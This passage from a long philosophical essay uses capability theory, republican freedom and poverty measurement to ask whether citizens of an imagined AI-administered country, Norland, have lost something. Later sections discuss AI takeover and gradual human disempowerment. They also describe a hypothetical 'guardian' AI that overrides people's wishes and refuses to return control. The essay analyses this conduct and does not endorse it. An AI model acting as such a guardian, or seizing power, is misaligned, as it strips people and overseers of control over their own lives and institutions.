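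This result is a serious problem for anyone who wants a theory of justice to respect people's preferences. It is less damaging to a baseline, because a baseline must be able to detect a loss that people have stopped minding. Sen rejects the idea that only people's utilities matter in ranking states of society, and without it the Pareto principle is much less compelling.

National averages also hide who gains and who loses. Parikh (2025), in *A Model for the Capability Approach*, imagines a town that can afford either a swimming pool or a bus line to a nearby city. The pool would help people who want to swim, and the bus would help people who need to reach jobs, so the town must compare both different capabilities and different people. Parikh would generally favor those who have least, but gives no rule for how much. He also notes that one person's new capability can harm someone else, as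 when a man learns to pick locks. In Norland, an adviser that helps one family win a place at a popular school may keep another child out. If we count only the first family's success, we will overstate how much control citizens have gained.

### What the Human Development Index measures

The best-known index of this kind is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. It combines three components:

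HDI = ∛(health × education × income)

Each component runs from 0 to 1 and shows where a country falls between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum. The health component uses life expectancy, on a scale from 20 to 85 years. The education component averages the years of schooling that a child starting school can expect, as a share of 18, and the average years that adults have completed, as a share of 15. The income component uses income per person, from $100 to $75,000 on a logarithmic scale, so an extra $1,000 counts for more in a poor country than in a rich one.

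Because the HDI multiplies its components, a country with one very low score does worse than it would on a simple average. But a gain in one component can still make up for a loss in another. Suppose children in a country can expect 13 years of schooling, adults have completed nine on average, and income is $20,000 per person. If expected schooling falls by half a year, a rise in income to about $22,400 would keep the HDI unchanged, so the index would not show that children had lost schooling.

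Something similar may be happening in many countries. Rao (2026), in *Human development is falling decades behind*, cites a Washington Post report that expected years of schooling have fallen in a third of the world's countries. The global HDI still rose in 2025, but only by 0.001, according to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026*. Before 2020 it typically rose by about 0.005 a year, and it has never grown so slowly outside the pandemic. UNDP had already described the rise projected in its previous report as the smallest since 1990, again excluding the pandemic, according to IISD's *Human Development Report 2025 Shows AI's Potential to Reignite Development* (2025).

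At the current pace, the world will reach UNDP's "very high" level of human development around 2060 instead of around 2030. UNDP's head, Alexander De Croo, told reporters that the world was losing "one full generation of human development". He was comparing the current pace with the progress UNDP expected, and the index still improved slightly from the year before. People can be seriously harmed by not getting what they had good reason to expect, especially in the poorest countries, where the projected shortfall is about two and a half times as large as in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. But the grandmother is making a different claim, that Norland is worse than it used to be.

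In *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns*, the press release for the report, UNDP attributes the slowdown to conflict, food insecurity and climate volatility, which it says make it harder for societies to recover from crises. The report also links the slowdown to the strain on nature, and traces both to broken relationships among people and between people and nature. AI is not among these causes, so the slowdown is not evidence that AI is making societies worse.

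The HDI also could not have detected the losses that worry the grandmother, because it has no component for practical reason, affiliation or control over public decisions. It counts years of schooling but doesn't measure what pupils learn to do, so 13 years with an AI teacher that never encourages questions count as much as 13 years of learning to argue. Norland's HDI would probably have risen throughout the period.

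UNDP's new Nature Relationship Index, which assesses whether nature is accessible, respected and safeguarded, illustrates how much a component missing from the HDI can matter. Countries with low HDI scores average 0.62 on it, countries with very high scores average 0.61, and those in the middle do worst. The low and very high groups have similar averages for different reasons, since people in poorer countries tend to live closer to nature and richer countries tend to protect habitats better. A country's HDI is therefore a poor guide to its score on nature. It might be an equally poor guide to how much say citizens have, but checking that would require other data.

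### Counting people who fall short

We can use thresholds to judge Norland without averaging across items. If the minimum for each item is 50, every item was above it a generation ago, and now only control is below it, at 40. On Nussbaum's view, extra income cannot make up for this shortfall. But her thresholds apply to each person, and a national average of 40 might mean that everybody has a little control or that a few people have a lot and the rest have almost none. To find out, we have to count how many people are below the threshold.

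The most widely used way of doing this comes from Alkire and Foster (2009), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*. It uses two cut-offs. The first is a minimum for each dimension, and anyone below it is deprived in that dimension. The second is the number of dimensions in which a person must be deprived to count as poor. Alkire and Foster then multiply the share of people who are poor (H) by the average share of dimensions in which those poor people are deprived (A):

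M0 = H × A

Suppose Norland has four inhabitants, each assessed on five dimensions, and that anyone deprived in at least two dimensions is poor. A generation ago, one inhabitant was deprived in one dimension, another in two, and the other two in none. Since then, all four have fallen below the minimum for control, and nothing else has changed.

| | A generation ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Deprivations of each person | 0, 1, 2, 0 | 1, 2, 3, 1 |
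| Poor people | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| H | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| A | 2/5 = 0.40 | (2 + 3)/10 = 0.50 |
| M0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

One can also read M0 as the number of deprivations among poor people divided by the maximum possible for the whole population. That was 2 out of 20 and is now 5 out of 20. Counting only how many people are poor would miss part of the change, because the person who started with two deprivations was already poor and has now lost something more.

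M0 is partly consistent with Nussbaum's rule against trade-offs, since a pay rise doesn't make a poor person who already has enough income any less poor by this measure. But if someone gains enough food and loses control over public decisions, she has the same number of deprivations as before. Researchers who think food matters more can give it a greater weight, but then they are back to choosing weights. Alkire and Foster accept that such weights can be value judgments and should be open to public debate.

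M0 also does not reflect how far below a minimum people are. If the minimum for control is 50 and a poor Norlander's score falls from 40 to 10, the gap grows from 20 to 80 percent of the minimum, but M0 does not change. Alkire and Foster therefore offer a second measure, which multiplies M0 by the average gap below the minimum. This measure works only if the distances between scores are meaningful. M0 requires only knowing who is below the minimum, which is a considerable advantage for something as hard to measure as control.

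UNDP and the University of Oxford use M0 for their global Multidimensional Poverty Index. The index has ten indicators of health, education and standard of living, and people count as poor if their weighted deprivations add up to at least a third of the total weight. According to UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index*, 1.2 billion of the 6.3 billion people in the 108 countries it covers are poor in this sense. The number has risen for the first time since the index began in 2010.

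Even this rise can be read in more than one way. UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) puts the increase at 51.5 million people and attributes part of it to population growth. In Angola and Zambia, the share of people who are poor fell but their number rose. In Nigeria, both have risen in the 2020s after large reductions in the previous decade. Mahapatra (2026), in *Overarching development deficit*, covers the same update under a headline saying that poverty is declining, but not fast enough. The share is the better figure for judging whether a typical Zambian is less likely to be poor, while the number shows how many people still need help. Anyone who says that poverty has worsened in Zambia should therefore specify which measure they mean.

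### The cut-off is also a choice

To see how much depends on where a threshold lies, apply the same minimum to all five of Norland's average scores.

| Minimum | Items below it a generation ago | Items below it now |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | None | None |
| 50 | None | Control |
| 65 | Control | Practical reason, affiliation, control |
| 80 | All five | Practical reason, affiliation, control |

The society counts as unchanged if the minimum is 35 and as worse off if it is 50 or 65. If the minimum is 80, the society counts as better off, because health and material conditions have risen above 80. A researcher who knew the scores in advance could pick the minimum that gave the answer she wanted.

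The second cut-off can matter just as much. The global poverty index counts a household as poor if it is deprived in at least a third of the weighted indicators. Cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water and electricity each have a weight of one eighteenth, so a family that cooks over a wood fire and has no electricity, no proper toilet and no safe water reaches only 22 percent and doesn't count as poor. If one of its children also misses school, the total rises to 39 percent and everyone in the household counts as poor. Alkire and Foster point out that if a single deprivation were enough, a long list would make most of the population poor, whereas requiring all of them would leave out a person who lacked everything except good health. These are reasons for a cut-off somewhere in the middle, but not for one third in particular.

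Any threshold also gives too much weight to small differences near it. If the threshold is 50, a citizen whose control falls from 51 to 49 becomes deprived, but one whose control falls from 95 to 55 does not, although her loss is twenty times as large. A government that wanted to reduce the number of deprived people cheaply would help those just below the threshold and neglect those far below it.

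Despite these problems, not every threshold is arbitrary. Researchers can treat thresholds as Sen treats weights, and accept a result only if it holds at every reasonable threshold. For Norland, any minimum above 40 and up to 60 shows a new shortfall in control and in nothing else. In the four-person example, everyone has one more deprivation than before, so no second cut-off could show an improvement. With a cut-off of one deprivation, M0 rises from 0.15 to 0.35, and with a cut-off of four, it is zero in both periods.

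It also helps to define a minimum by what people can do. "Can find out why an official decision went against her and get someone to reconsider it" is a better minimum than "scores 50", because people can argue about whether citizens need that ability before they know how many have it. They will still disagree about borderline cases, such as someone who can do it only with a lawyer.

### A loss is not yet an overall decline

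When the grandmother says that Norland has declined, she could mean that Norlanders have lost something important or that Norland is worse overall. A patient whose leg is amputated to save her life has lost something important, although she is much better off than she would have been without the operation. Her survival is no reason to refuse her a prosthesis. The methods differ in which of the two claims they can support.

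| Method | Result for Norland | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing item by item | Three losses and two gains | Something has been lost |
| Dominance | No verdict | Worse overall, but only if nothing has improved |
| One set of weights | A rise or a fall, depending on the weights | Better or worse overall, for people who accept the weights |
| Intersection approach | No verdict with the two sets used here | Better or worse overall, if all admissible weights agree |
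| Threshold of 50 | A new shortfall in control | A serious loss, but an overall decline only if gains cannot outweigh a shortfall |
| M0 | A rise in the four-person example | More deprivation among the poor, whatever has happened to everyone else |

The claim that something has been lost requires much less agreement, which is why Ruth and Henrik could accept the first row of the table while disagreeing about the third.

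The grandson may object that the weaker claim is too easy to make. With a long enough list, almost every change involves some loss, so people could say every society has lost something. This is a good reason to avoid long lists and not to call every loss a decline. But the objection has less force when the list is short, people with opposed values accept its items, and the fall is large. In Norland, control over public decisions has dropped by a third, taking it from enough to too little under a wide range of thresholds.

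A claim of loss can also be useful when nobody can establish an overall decline. The reform in the earlier example would make Norland better than it is now in two respects and worse in none, so it is an improvement by dominance, whatever the weights. The grandmother and her grandson could both support it while disagreeing about whether the country was better forty years ago. They would need weights again only if the reform made something worse, for instance if people sometimes overruled the AI systems' medical decisions and health fell from 85 to 82.

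## Is anything lost if AI systems provide the goods and people give up control?

Suppose Norlanders reject the reform because their health would suffer slightly, and they would rather let the AI systems keep deciding. Nobody has forced them, and people often hand tasks to others without being worse off. Whether the Norlanders lose anything depends partly on whether they could still change their minds.

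### Handing over a task

Someone who can cook but lets a machine do it still has the capability. But in 1993 the philosopher G. A. Cohen suspected that Sen's approach was "athletic", valuing what people achieve through active choice and neglecting what others do for them. If Cohen were right, Norlanders would lose something whenever a machine helped them. *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, a later defense of Sen's approach, describes his criticism as influential.

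Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, answers Cohen by distinguishing choice from preference. In one of Sen's examples, doctors withhold a treatment from an unconscious patient because they know she didn't want it, although they think it would improve her chances. She makes no choice, but the outcome depends on her preference. A Norlander is in a similar position when her AI adviser fills in her tax return as she would want.

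Pettit says that a person is free only if her preference is in control, so that she would have got something else if she had wanted something else. If getting what she wanted were enough, prisoners could free themselves by learning to like prison. The grandson may enjoy the career an AI system picked for him, but he was lucky rather than free if the system would have picked it whatever he wanted.

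People can also control an arrangement without watching it all the time, provided they would step in and change it if it stopped serving their preferences. Pettit calls this virtual control. It makes delegation compatible with freedom, but only if people can tell when something has gone wrong. Someone who can't cook can still taste that a meal is burnt, but someone who can't follow tax rules may never notice her adviser's mistake. People therefore most need to keep the ability to judge results, which for some tasks takes nearly as much knowledge as doing the work.

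Nussbaum adds that capabilities would be "pointless and idle" if people slept all through life. Having many opportunities would not make a society good if nobody ever took them. But this is an extreme case. Norlanders still fall in love, play games and see their friends, and the example does not show that they must also do tasks like filling in their own tax returns.

### How an unused opportunity disappears

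People who freely hand over a task may later be unable to take it back because their skills have decayed. It is hard to say exactly when a decayed skill stops being a capability. A retired accountant who could relearn how to read a public budget in a weekend still has a real opportunity to read one. If relearning would take her three years of study, she probably doesn't. Her opportunity also depends on whether anybody still teaches the subject. Experiments would have to show how quickly people who use AI lose their skills, but the loss would count even if they had chosen to stop practicing.

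Children may never acquire the skill. The grandmother could decide to stop reading budgets, but her grandson never had that choice. Nussbaum regards the destruction of capabilities in children as particularly grave and says it should be off-limits, even though she leaves many risky choices to adults. Norland could respect both generations by teaching every child to contest a decision and then letting adults do as they like.

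But a country has less reason to pay for lessons that it expects nobody to use. Kulveit and colleagues call a similar process anticipatory disinvestment. When people expect AI to take over a task, firms and workers stop investing in the human ability to do it, which makes the takeover more likely. Norland could therefore lose a skill before AI systems can replace it well.

An option can also disappear because too few other people use it. Suppose a town council needs nine members and twelve residents are willing to serve. If four of them decide they would rather garden, the council closes and an AI system takes over its work. Each of the four chose to give up only their own seat, and a capability theorist has to respect that choice, but the other eight have lost the chance to serve, which they still wanted. The four have lost an option too, because none of them can go back. Asking each resident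 whether she chose freely would miss these losses, so we have to compare what people could do before and after the council closed.

Nobody can keep every skill alive, and most losses do little harm. Nussbaum takes two ideas from Wolff and de-Shalit that help in choosing which skills to protect. A "fertile functioning" tends to promote other capabilities, and a "corrosive disadvantage" damages many of them. For Vasanti, the woman in Gujarat, access to credit was fertile because it helped her to work, take part in politics and stay away from her violent husband. Shoeing horses is no longer fertile, but being able to judge an AI adviser's work probably is, because it lets people delegate safely in medicine, money and law.

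### Goods that someone could take away

Pettit imagines a ruler who, perhaps on a whim, spends his oil income on his very poor subjects. They get plenty of food, excellent teachers, cheap helicopter travel and treatment at the best hospitals abroad. They can turn down any of it, and the ruler will very probably stay generous. Pettit says they have good prospects but no capabilities, because everything they get depends on the favor of a ruler who could stop giving at any time.

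His argument extends the one about the prisoner. If a ruler's favor were enough to make people free, subjects who had annoyed him could free themselves by learning to flatter him. This is a republican view of freedom, in the old sense unrelated to political parties. On this view, a person who is subject to another's arbitrary power is not free, even if the other never uses it.

Pettit offered this to defend Sen, but Sen took it as an objection. Qizilbash, in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, describes how Sen replied by comparing three situations of a disabled woman. The table adds a Norlander who wants to contest a decision but can't without an AI adviser.

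| The disabled woman | The Norlander | Able to do it? | Free in the republican sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody helps her leave the house | Has no adviser | No | No |
| Volunteers always help her | Has an adviser that a company provides and could withdraw | Yes | No |
| Servants have to help her | Has an adviser that the company must provide by law | Yes | Yes |

Sen thinks the woman is able to go out whether volunteers or servants help her, and he wants a theory that distinguishes both cases from being stuck at home. This is a good reason not to build republican freedom into the definition of a capability. Pettit admits that his ruler's subjects are much better off than before, but if we recorded only whether they have capabilities in Pettit's sense, we would see no change. A baseline should record separately what people can do and whether someone could stop them.

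Qizilbash suggests that a longer list of capabilities can partly capture this difference. If the woman's self-respect requires that she not depend on volunteers, she lacks something with volunteers that she would have with servants. Nussbaum's list includes the social bases of self-respect, so an assessment using it could detect the difference. Asking directly who could withdraw the help would be more reliable, because people disagree about which kinds of dependence threaten self-respect.

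Pettit's favorite example is Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband lets her do almost anything she likes except eat macaroons. Pettit considers her unfree because her husband could restrict her whenever he wanted. Qizilbash points out that capability theorists would also worry that her marriage has shaped her desires, and Nora says at the end that she took on her husband's tastes or pretended to. Both complaints could apply in Norland, where the same systems meet people's needs and teach them what to want. But solving one problem would not solve the other; for example, a law against withdrawing the advisers wouldn't make their teaching any less one-sided.

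Not every kind of dependence is a loss. Nussbaum points out that everybody depends heavily on others for part of their life, and some people for all of it. Pettit accepts this and objects only to dependence that puts people at someone's mercy. He worries, for example, that a disabled person who desperately needs a particular helper will put up with petty interference instead of complaining. The same worry could apply to Norlanders, since a family that needs help from the company's adviser to complain about the company has good reason to keep quiet.

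### Security and domination

The idea of secure capabilities, which Nussbaum borrowed, concerns a different risk, that people could lose what they have. In *On Fertile Functionings*, Wolff and de-Shalit add that people need to be free from constant worry about such losses. In their earlier book, they call their modified version of the capability approach the "genuine opportunity for secure functioning" view.

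A person can be insecure without anyone dominating her. A farmer who owns a well in a drought-prone area may lose her water, although nobody else has power over it. The ruler's subjects may be secure if he is unlikely to change his mind, but he still dominates them.

Security depends heavily on the probability of loss. If the company has a 1 percent chance each year of withdrawing its advisers, the chance that it does so within forty years is about 33 percent. If the annual chance is 0.1 percent, the forty-year chance is about 4 percent. Norlanders are much more secure in the second case, but in both cases the company could withdraw the advisers if it chose. Pettit does allow that independence from others' favor comes in degrees, depending on how hard it is for them to impose their will. A rival adviser that people could easily switch to would therefore make Norlanders both more secure and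 less dominated.

Nussbaum says a constitution that is hard to amend can make capabilities more secure, but only if people have access to courts and good reason to trust the judges. If people in Norland can't bring a case without an AI adviser, they depend on the adviser's owner for access to courts, even when their case is against that owner.

*Digital Domination* (2025) applies republican liberty to AI. It uses Pettit's term "antipower" for what people in this position lack, which is the ability to exercise power in return over those who govern their lives. A right to sue would give Norlanders some antipower, provided they could use it without the company's help.

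### Control as the capability

Some people have no use for certain opportunities on Nussbaum's list, as the example of asexuality showed. To include them, Begon (2017), in *Capabilities for All*, proposes asking which areas of life people should control instead of which activities a dignified life requires. A celibate believer and a free-love hippy can both want control over their sexual lives, though they would use it very differently.

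The proposal changes what a provider has to supply. Suppose Lise, a Norlander, sings for a living and needs heart medicine. The AI health system offers her the most effective drug, which would roughen her voice, and she can accept or refuse it. She has the opportunity to be healthy. But on Begon's view she should also be able to pursue other aims when making decisions about her health, perhaps by taking a weaker drug that spares her voice. A system could therefore keep the whole country healthy and still leave people with little control over their health.

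One objection is that this forces autonomy on people who don't want it. Begon replies that people may use their control to choose a life in which they rarely exercise it, as Agnes did when she entered her convent, and that they need not even keep their autonomy over time. Nussbaum is stricter and thinks the state is often justified in stopping adults from permanently giving up a major capability. She would ban slavery even if the slave had agreed to it and most people favored it.

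When a person gives up control only over her own life, Begon's position seems more consistent with letting people live by their own values. But it doesn't support the permanent transfer of public decisions that Viktor wanted, because Begon denies that people may use their control to limit others' freedom.

Reading capabilities as control also doesn't solve the problem of the generous ruler. His subjects can choose their own food, schools and doctors, so they control these areas of their lives for as long as he lets them. Begon's proposal would need Pettit's condition as well.

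### Losing influence together

Kulveit and colleagues explain how a whole population could come to depend on someone's favor without any change in the law. They start from the claim that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want because people influence them. People do this deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and without trying because these systems need their work and thought. For example, shops sell coffee that ordinary people can afford because ordinary people have money, which they mostly earn by working. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP pays for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent.

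If AI does the work, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike achieves little when machines can replace the strikers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think. Losing influence in one area can also cause losses in another, as when companies use their wealth to shape laws that would have restrained them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose influence over what happens to them, and might eventually be unable to meet even basic needs.

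Pettit's ruler can act on a whim because his income comes from oil and he needs nothing from his subjects. Income from AI could have the same effect in Norland.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that people who are needed less will have less influence. Retired people do little paid work, but they vote, and governments are often careful not to cut their pensions. This may be partly because governments still need workers, soldiers and officials, who have parents of their own and expect to grow old. No country has yet been in a position where almost nobody's cooperation is needed, so we don't know whether votes would still count for much. The argument gives good reason to think that gradual disempowerment is possible, but it doesn't show how likely it is.

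### Power over people and power to act

"Disempowerment" can mean several things, and not all of them apply to Norland. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes power over someone, the ability to get that person to do what they otherwise wouldn't, from the power to do things oneself. Power over others isn't always bad. A basketball coach has power over the players, but they have agreed to it and it helps them. Bales uses the distinction to describe two forms of disempowerment and adds a third, which concerns humanity's influence over the direction of civilization.

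| Form of disempowerment | What it involves | Norland |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Someone has illegitimate power over people | Possibly, if the systems or their owners don't answer to citizens |
| Incapacitation | People can't build flourishing lives | Mostly not, since they are healthier and richer |
| Disenfranchisement | People lose influence over where society is going | Yes, to the extent that they can't redirect the systems |

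Bales is mainly concerned with AI systems that actively seize power, which nobody in Norland has seen. But he mentions that AI might also make the world so complex that people struggle to understand or shape it, which is much closer to the grandmother's complaint. He leaves open how bad each form of losing control would be, and notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from the loss of democratic control. The table therefore helps identify what Norlanders have lost, but the baseline still needs to include a reason why the loss matters.

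### One vote in eight million

Disenfranchisement is hard to record on a list applied to each person separately. Suppose Norland's eight million voters share control equally, so that each has one eight-millionth of it. When the AI systems take over every public decision, the grandson loses only that share, which hardly seems to matter to him, although the public has lost all its control. A utilitarian could add up the losses, but Nussbaum refuses to judge societies by totals.

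Each person's loss probably shouldn't be measured by their share of control. A singer in a choir of eighty contributes roughly an eightieth of the sound, but if the choir closes, she and every other member lose the whole opportunity to sing a requiem with it. Similarly, if citizens' choices no longer affect what happens, every Norlander loses the ability to participate effectively in politics, which is part of the tenth item on Nussbaum's list.

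This works only if researchers check whether participation has any effect, because counting voters or appeals would not reveal a loss of influence. Suppose citizens organized against twenty official decisions a generation ago and changed eight of them, but changed none of the twenty they organized against last year. If their objections were about equally good in both periods, each citizen has less opportunity to participate effectively, even if everyone still has the right to vote.

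One could instead say that the public as a group has the capability to direct its institutions. Nussbaum resists this because she thinks capabilities belong first to individuals and only derivatively to groups. Many poor people in Gujarat, for example, identify with their state's development although they gain little from it. Similarly, if a hundred engineers could redirect all of Norland's AI systems, one might say that Norlanders as a group were in control, although almost none of them took part. A measure of group control would have to include who takes part.

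A baseline could also treat collective control as a condition that makes other capabilities possible. The political theorist Breena Holland calls a working natural environment a "meta-capability" because every capability on Nussbaum's list depends on it. Robeyns agrees that people can't live without the environment but objects that it isn't a capability, since capabilities are real opportunities to do or be something. Collective control fits both Holland's description and Robeyns's definition better than the environment does. It protects people's health and income from systems that go wrong, and it is also something people do together. A baseline could include it for either reason, so Henrik and Ruth would not have to agree on which.

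Rawls's political liberties are less useful here. Guaranteeing their fair value does not prevent a loss that everyone shares. His rule for matters that affect everyone alike would help only if citizens need influence over their institutions, and Rawls bases that need on an ideal of citizenship that Henrik rejects.

### How much must citizens do?

People can have collective control without all being active in politics. Pettit describes three ways citizens can influence a government while doing little themselves. Officials may fear how the public will react. Activists may act for people who approve of their work, as a consumer movement does for shoppers. And officials may have to live under their own laws, so that they suffer if everyone else does.

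This supports part of Viktor's view. If 30 percent of Norlanders can still follow public decisions, and the other 70 percent would back them when something went wrong, the public may have more control than you would expect from the 30 percent figure alone. On Nussbaum's view, people who can't follow the decisions still fall short as individuals, but they are better off than they would be if nobody could.

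AI administration could weaken all three kinds of influence. Officials have less to fear if the public can't tell a good decision from a bad one. Activists can't represent people well if they don't understand the systems either. An AI system isn't affected by the taxes it sets or the schools it assigns children to. Its engineers and owners do live in Norland, but they may be able to use their money to avoid any trouble the system causes.

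### A provider that never fails

Much of the case so far for keeping control rests on the risk that something will go wrong. Suppose instead that an AI provider is completely reliable and wants people to do well, and that everyone knows this. Norlanders might still lose something, depending on how the provider treats what they want.

- A guardian gives people what is best for them, whatever they ask for, and won't return control.
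- A patron gives people what they ask for. It could stop if it chose to, but it never will.
- A servant does what people ask and has to return control when they want it back. People keep enough skill to judge its work.

| What people lose | With a guardian | With a patron | With a servant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hedonist welfarist | Nothing, if they are as happy as before | Nothing | Nothing |
| A republican | Freedom | Freedom | Nothing |
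| A capability theorist | Practical reason and political control | Disputed | Nothing important |

A welfarist judges a society only by how well its members' lives go. Henrik is a welfarist who counts only pleasure. He wanted political control as insurance, and he doesn't need it if the harm he feared can't happen. Other welfarists may think something is lost, because several objective lists count autonomy and achievement as good for people in themselves, and life under a guardian contains less of both. They could still accept the guardian if it brought large enough gains in health and happiness.

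*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) rejects this kind of exchange, arguing that no reward can adequately compensate for the loss of autonomy. It compares people who have lost their autonomy to slaves, whose lives someone else controls. The comparison fits the guardian, which overrides what people want, but it fits the servant much less well, because someone who can take a decision back has not lost control of her life. The claim that no reward could be enough is also hard to accept without exception, since a person might reasonably give up some autonomy to save her child's life.

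A republican would object to both the patron and the guardian, however kind they are. The objection is weaker if the patron cannot stop helping. Suppose engineers build it so that it must carry out people's wishes, and nobody can alter it afterwards. People would then have no reason to flatter it, because its help would not depend on its goodwill. But they would also be unable to change it if they came to want a different arrangement, so they would have lost some control even though nobody had power over them.

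Capability theorists would disagree about the patron. Sen could say that people have the capabilities it gives them, just as the disabled woman can go out with the help of reliable volunteers. The patron would also meet Wolff and de-Shalit's concern about security, because nobody has to worry about losing anything. Nussbaum might still ask whether people who depend on a patron have the social bases of self-respect. All of them would want to know whether the public can still make political choices together, since a patron that grants millions of separate wishes may leave nobody able to make shared decisions.

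The example of the servant shows that people can let AI do most of the work without losing anything important, as long as they keep the power to take decisions back and the skill to know when they should. Keeping both takes time and effort, and in a country with a perfect provider it would not make people healthier or safer. Henrik would call that effort a waste, while the grandmother would say that running one's own country requires it.

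Pettit suggests that in normal circumstances people should perhaps never give up capabilities for better prospects, but accepts that flattering a ruler may be better than starving. Suppose an epidemic reaches Norland and only a guardian can stop it. Nussbaum thinks that one choice can be clearly better than another and still wrong someone, as when Eteocles, in a play by Aeschylus, kills his brother to save his city. Norlanders could be right to accept the guardian and still lose something that no citizen should have to give up. Nussbaum would ask how they could regain control without bringing back the disease.

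## What does the baseline show about societies that use AI today?

Researchers have begun to examine whether people keep their abilities when AI does part of the work, mostly in studies from 2025 and 2026. Few of these researchers had a capability list in mind. They measured exam grades, loneliness and how many bowel growths doctors found, so we have to work out which capability, if any, each result concerns.

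### Capability theory applied to AI

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, made an early attempt to state in mathematical terms what the capability approach requires of AI systems. They express what a person does or is as

b = f(x; s, c)

where x stands for her resources, s for the conditions of her society, c for her own characteristics and f for how she uses what she has. For example, an older woman can read library books if she can afford the trip to the library, has learned to read, and lives in a place that has libraries and lets her use them.

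A person's freedom is the set of everything she could do or be by choosing differently. London and Heidari rate these options on Nussbaum's ten capabilities and set a minimum for each. An AI system wrongs her if it leaves her with no option that meets all ten minimums. They intend this as a weak rule, and add that a system must also respect her considered plans for her life.

London and Heidari let the minimums depend on a person's characteristics because some people with profound disabilities could never reach the usual ones. In their model, these characteristics include learned skills such as reading, which could cause problems in comparisons over time. If the grandson's minimum dropped because he had never learned to follow a tax rule, his inability to follow one could not put him below it. The adjustment should therefore apply only to disability, which is evidently what they had in mind.

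UNDP's 2025 Human Development Report, *A matter of choice*, applies the capability approach to whole societies. UNDP argues that the effects of AI depend more on people's choices than on the technology, and that AI should add to what people can do instead of replacing them. It surveyed more than 21,000 people in 21 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. About a fifth were already using AI for education, health or work, and outside the most developed countries about two thirds expected to do so within a year. According to IISD, 61 percent expected AI to augment their work and 51 percent expected it to automate some of it, but only 13 percent thought it could lead to job losses.

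The survey also asked how much control people felt they had over their lives, and how much they expected to have in five years as AI spread. Older people expected to lose more control than younger people did, much like the grandmother and her grandson. These forecasts do not show what AI has done to anyone's functionings or capabilities. They may be wrong, and some people may expect no loss because they have stopped wanting much control.

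Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, used Nussbaum's list to evaluate particular tools. They asked 12 people to research a question about reproductive health, such as whether birth control causes depression. Each person used ChatGPT, Google Search and Layla's Got You, a simpler chatbot that gives fixed answers to keywords. The participants then discussed how each tool had affected the relevant capabilities.

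The same feature often helped one person and hindered another. Google's separate sources let people compare claims and decide what to believe, which the researchers counted as a gain in practical reason. But some people found there was too much to read and only skimmed. ChatGPT's advice was easier to act on, but its tone discouraged checking. One woman said she knew she shouldn't trust it much, but did "because it's given to me so confidently". Layla's Got You tended to send people to a doctor, which helps only those who can see one soon.

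A sample of twelve people, most of them highly educated, can't show how common any of this is. An hour-long session also mostly shows functionings (what people do) rather than capabilities (what they are able to do). A person who doesn't check a chatbot's sources may still be able to. For example, when one participant asked ChatGPT for statistics and it supplied links, the participant went back to judging sources.

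*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) is a test of AI models based on Sen's distinction between having a right and being able to use it. It contains 400 messages from imaginary people in more than 80 regions, each facing circumstances that rule out the obvious remedy. In one, a doctoral student in the United States can't attend her father's burial because of a travel ban. All 15 models tested were better at understanding the person's situation than at giving advice the person could follow. The gap averaged 24 percent, though it was only 5 percent for the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol. No model averaged more than 3.1 out of 5 for the safety of its advice.

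An AI model did the scoring, but on a sample its scores closely matched those of people from the regions concerned. The results suggest that AI advisers are most helpful to people who are already free to act. They don't show that anyone gained or lost a capability, because no real people followed the advice.

### Thought and education

The difference between functionings and capabilities is easiest to test in learning. A student who solves an equation with a chatbot has solved it, but only an exam without the chatbot shows whether she can do it herself. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 800 papers relevant to AI in schools and found strong causal evidence in only 20. AI improved students' work while they had access to it, but the results were mixed when they worked without it.

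In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025), nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints, or with neither. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent, but when those students took an exam without it, they scored 17 percent lower than students who had practiced with neither version. The version that gave hints raised practice scores even more and largely avoided the later loss.

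Three randomized trials reported in 2026 tested AI tutors in ordinary teaching. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes one of them. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) covers 18 middle schools in Tennessee, and *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,379 students at the University of Maryland. The last column of the table shows the rank to which each effect would move a student in the middle of the class, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

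| Trial | How students used AI | Effect in standard deviations | New rank of a middling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks, led by teachers | +0.26 in mathematics | 60th percentile |
| Tennessee | Khan Academy exercises with an AI tutor, in remedial sessions | +0.06 to +0.08 in mathematics over a school year | 52nd or 53rd percentile |
| Maryland | A tutor built into the course website for one semester | −0.37 in final grades, comparing sections of the same course | 36th percentile |

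Students in Sierra Leone gained more than a year of typical progress, although Google was testing its own product. Stronger students gained the most, so the tutor was least helpful to those most likely to be below a minimum.

In Tennessee, the AI tutor may have added little, since the gains resembled those from Khan Academy exercises without it. Almost every student tried the tutor, but the median student messaged it in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made an error.

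The most troubling result comes from Maryland, where Liu and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors would offer the AI tutor. In the classes that had it, participation in online discussions, assignments and quizzes fell by 0.90 standard deviations. Nearly three quarters of students' requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1 percent were for feedback on their own work. Grades across all courses fell by 0.29 standard deviations, though this estimate is less certain. With only 30 instructors, a few unusual classes could have influenced the results.

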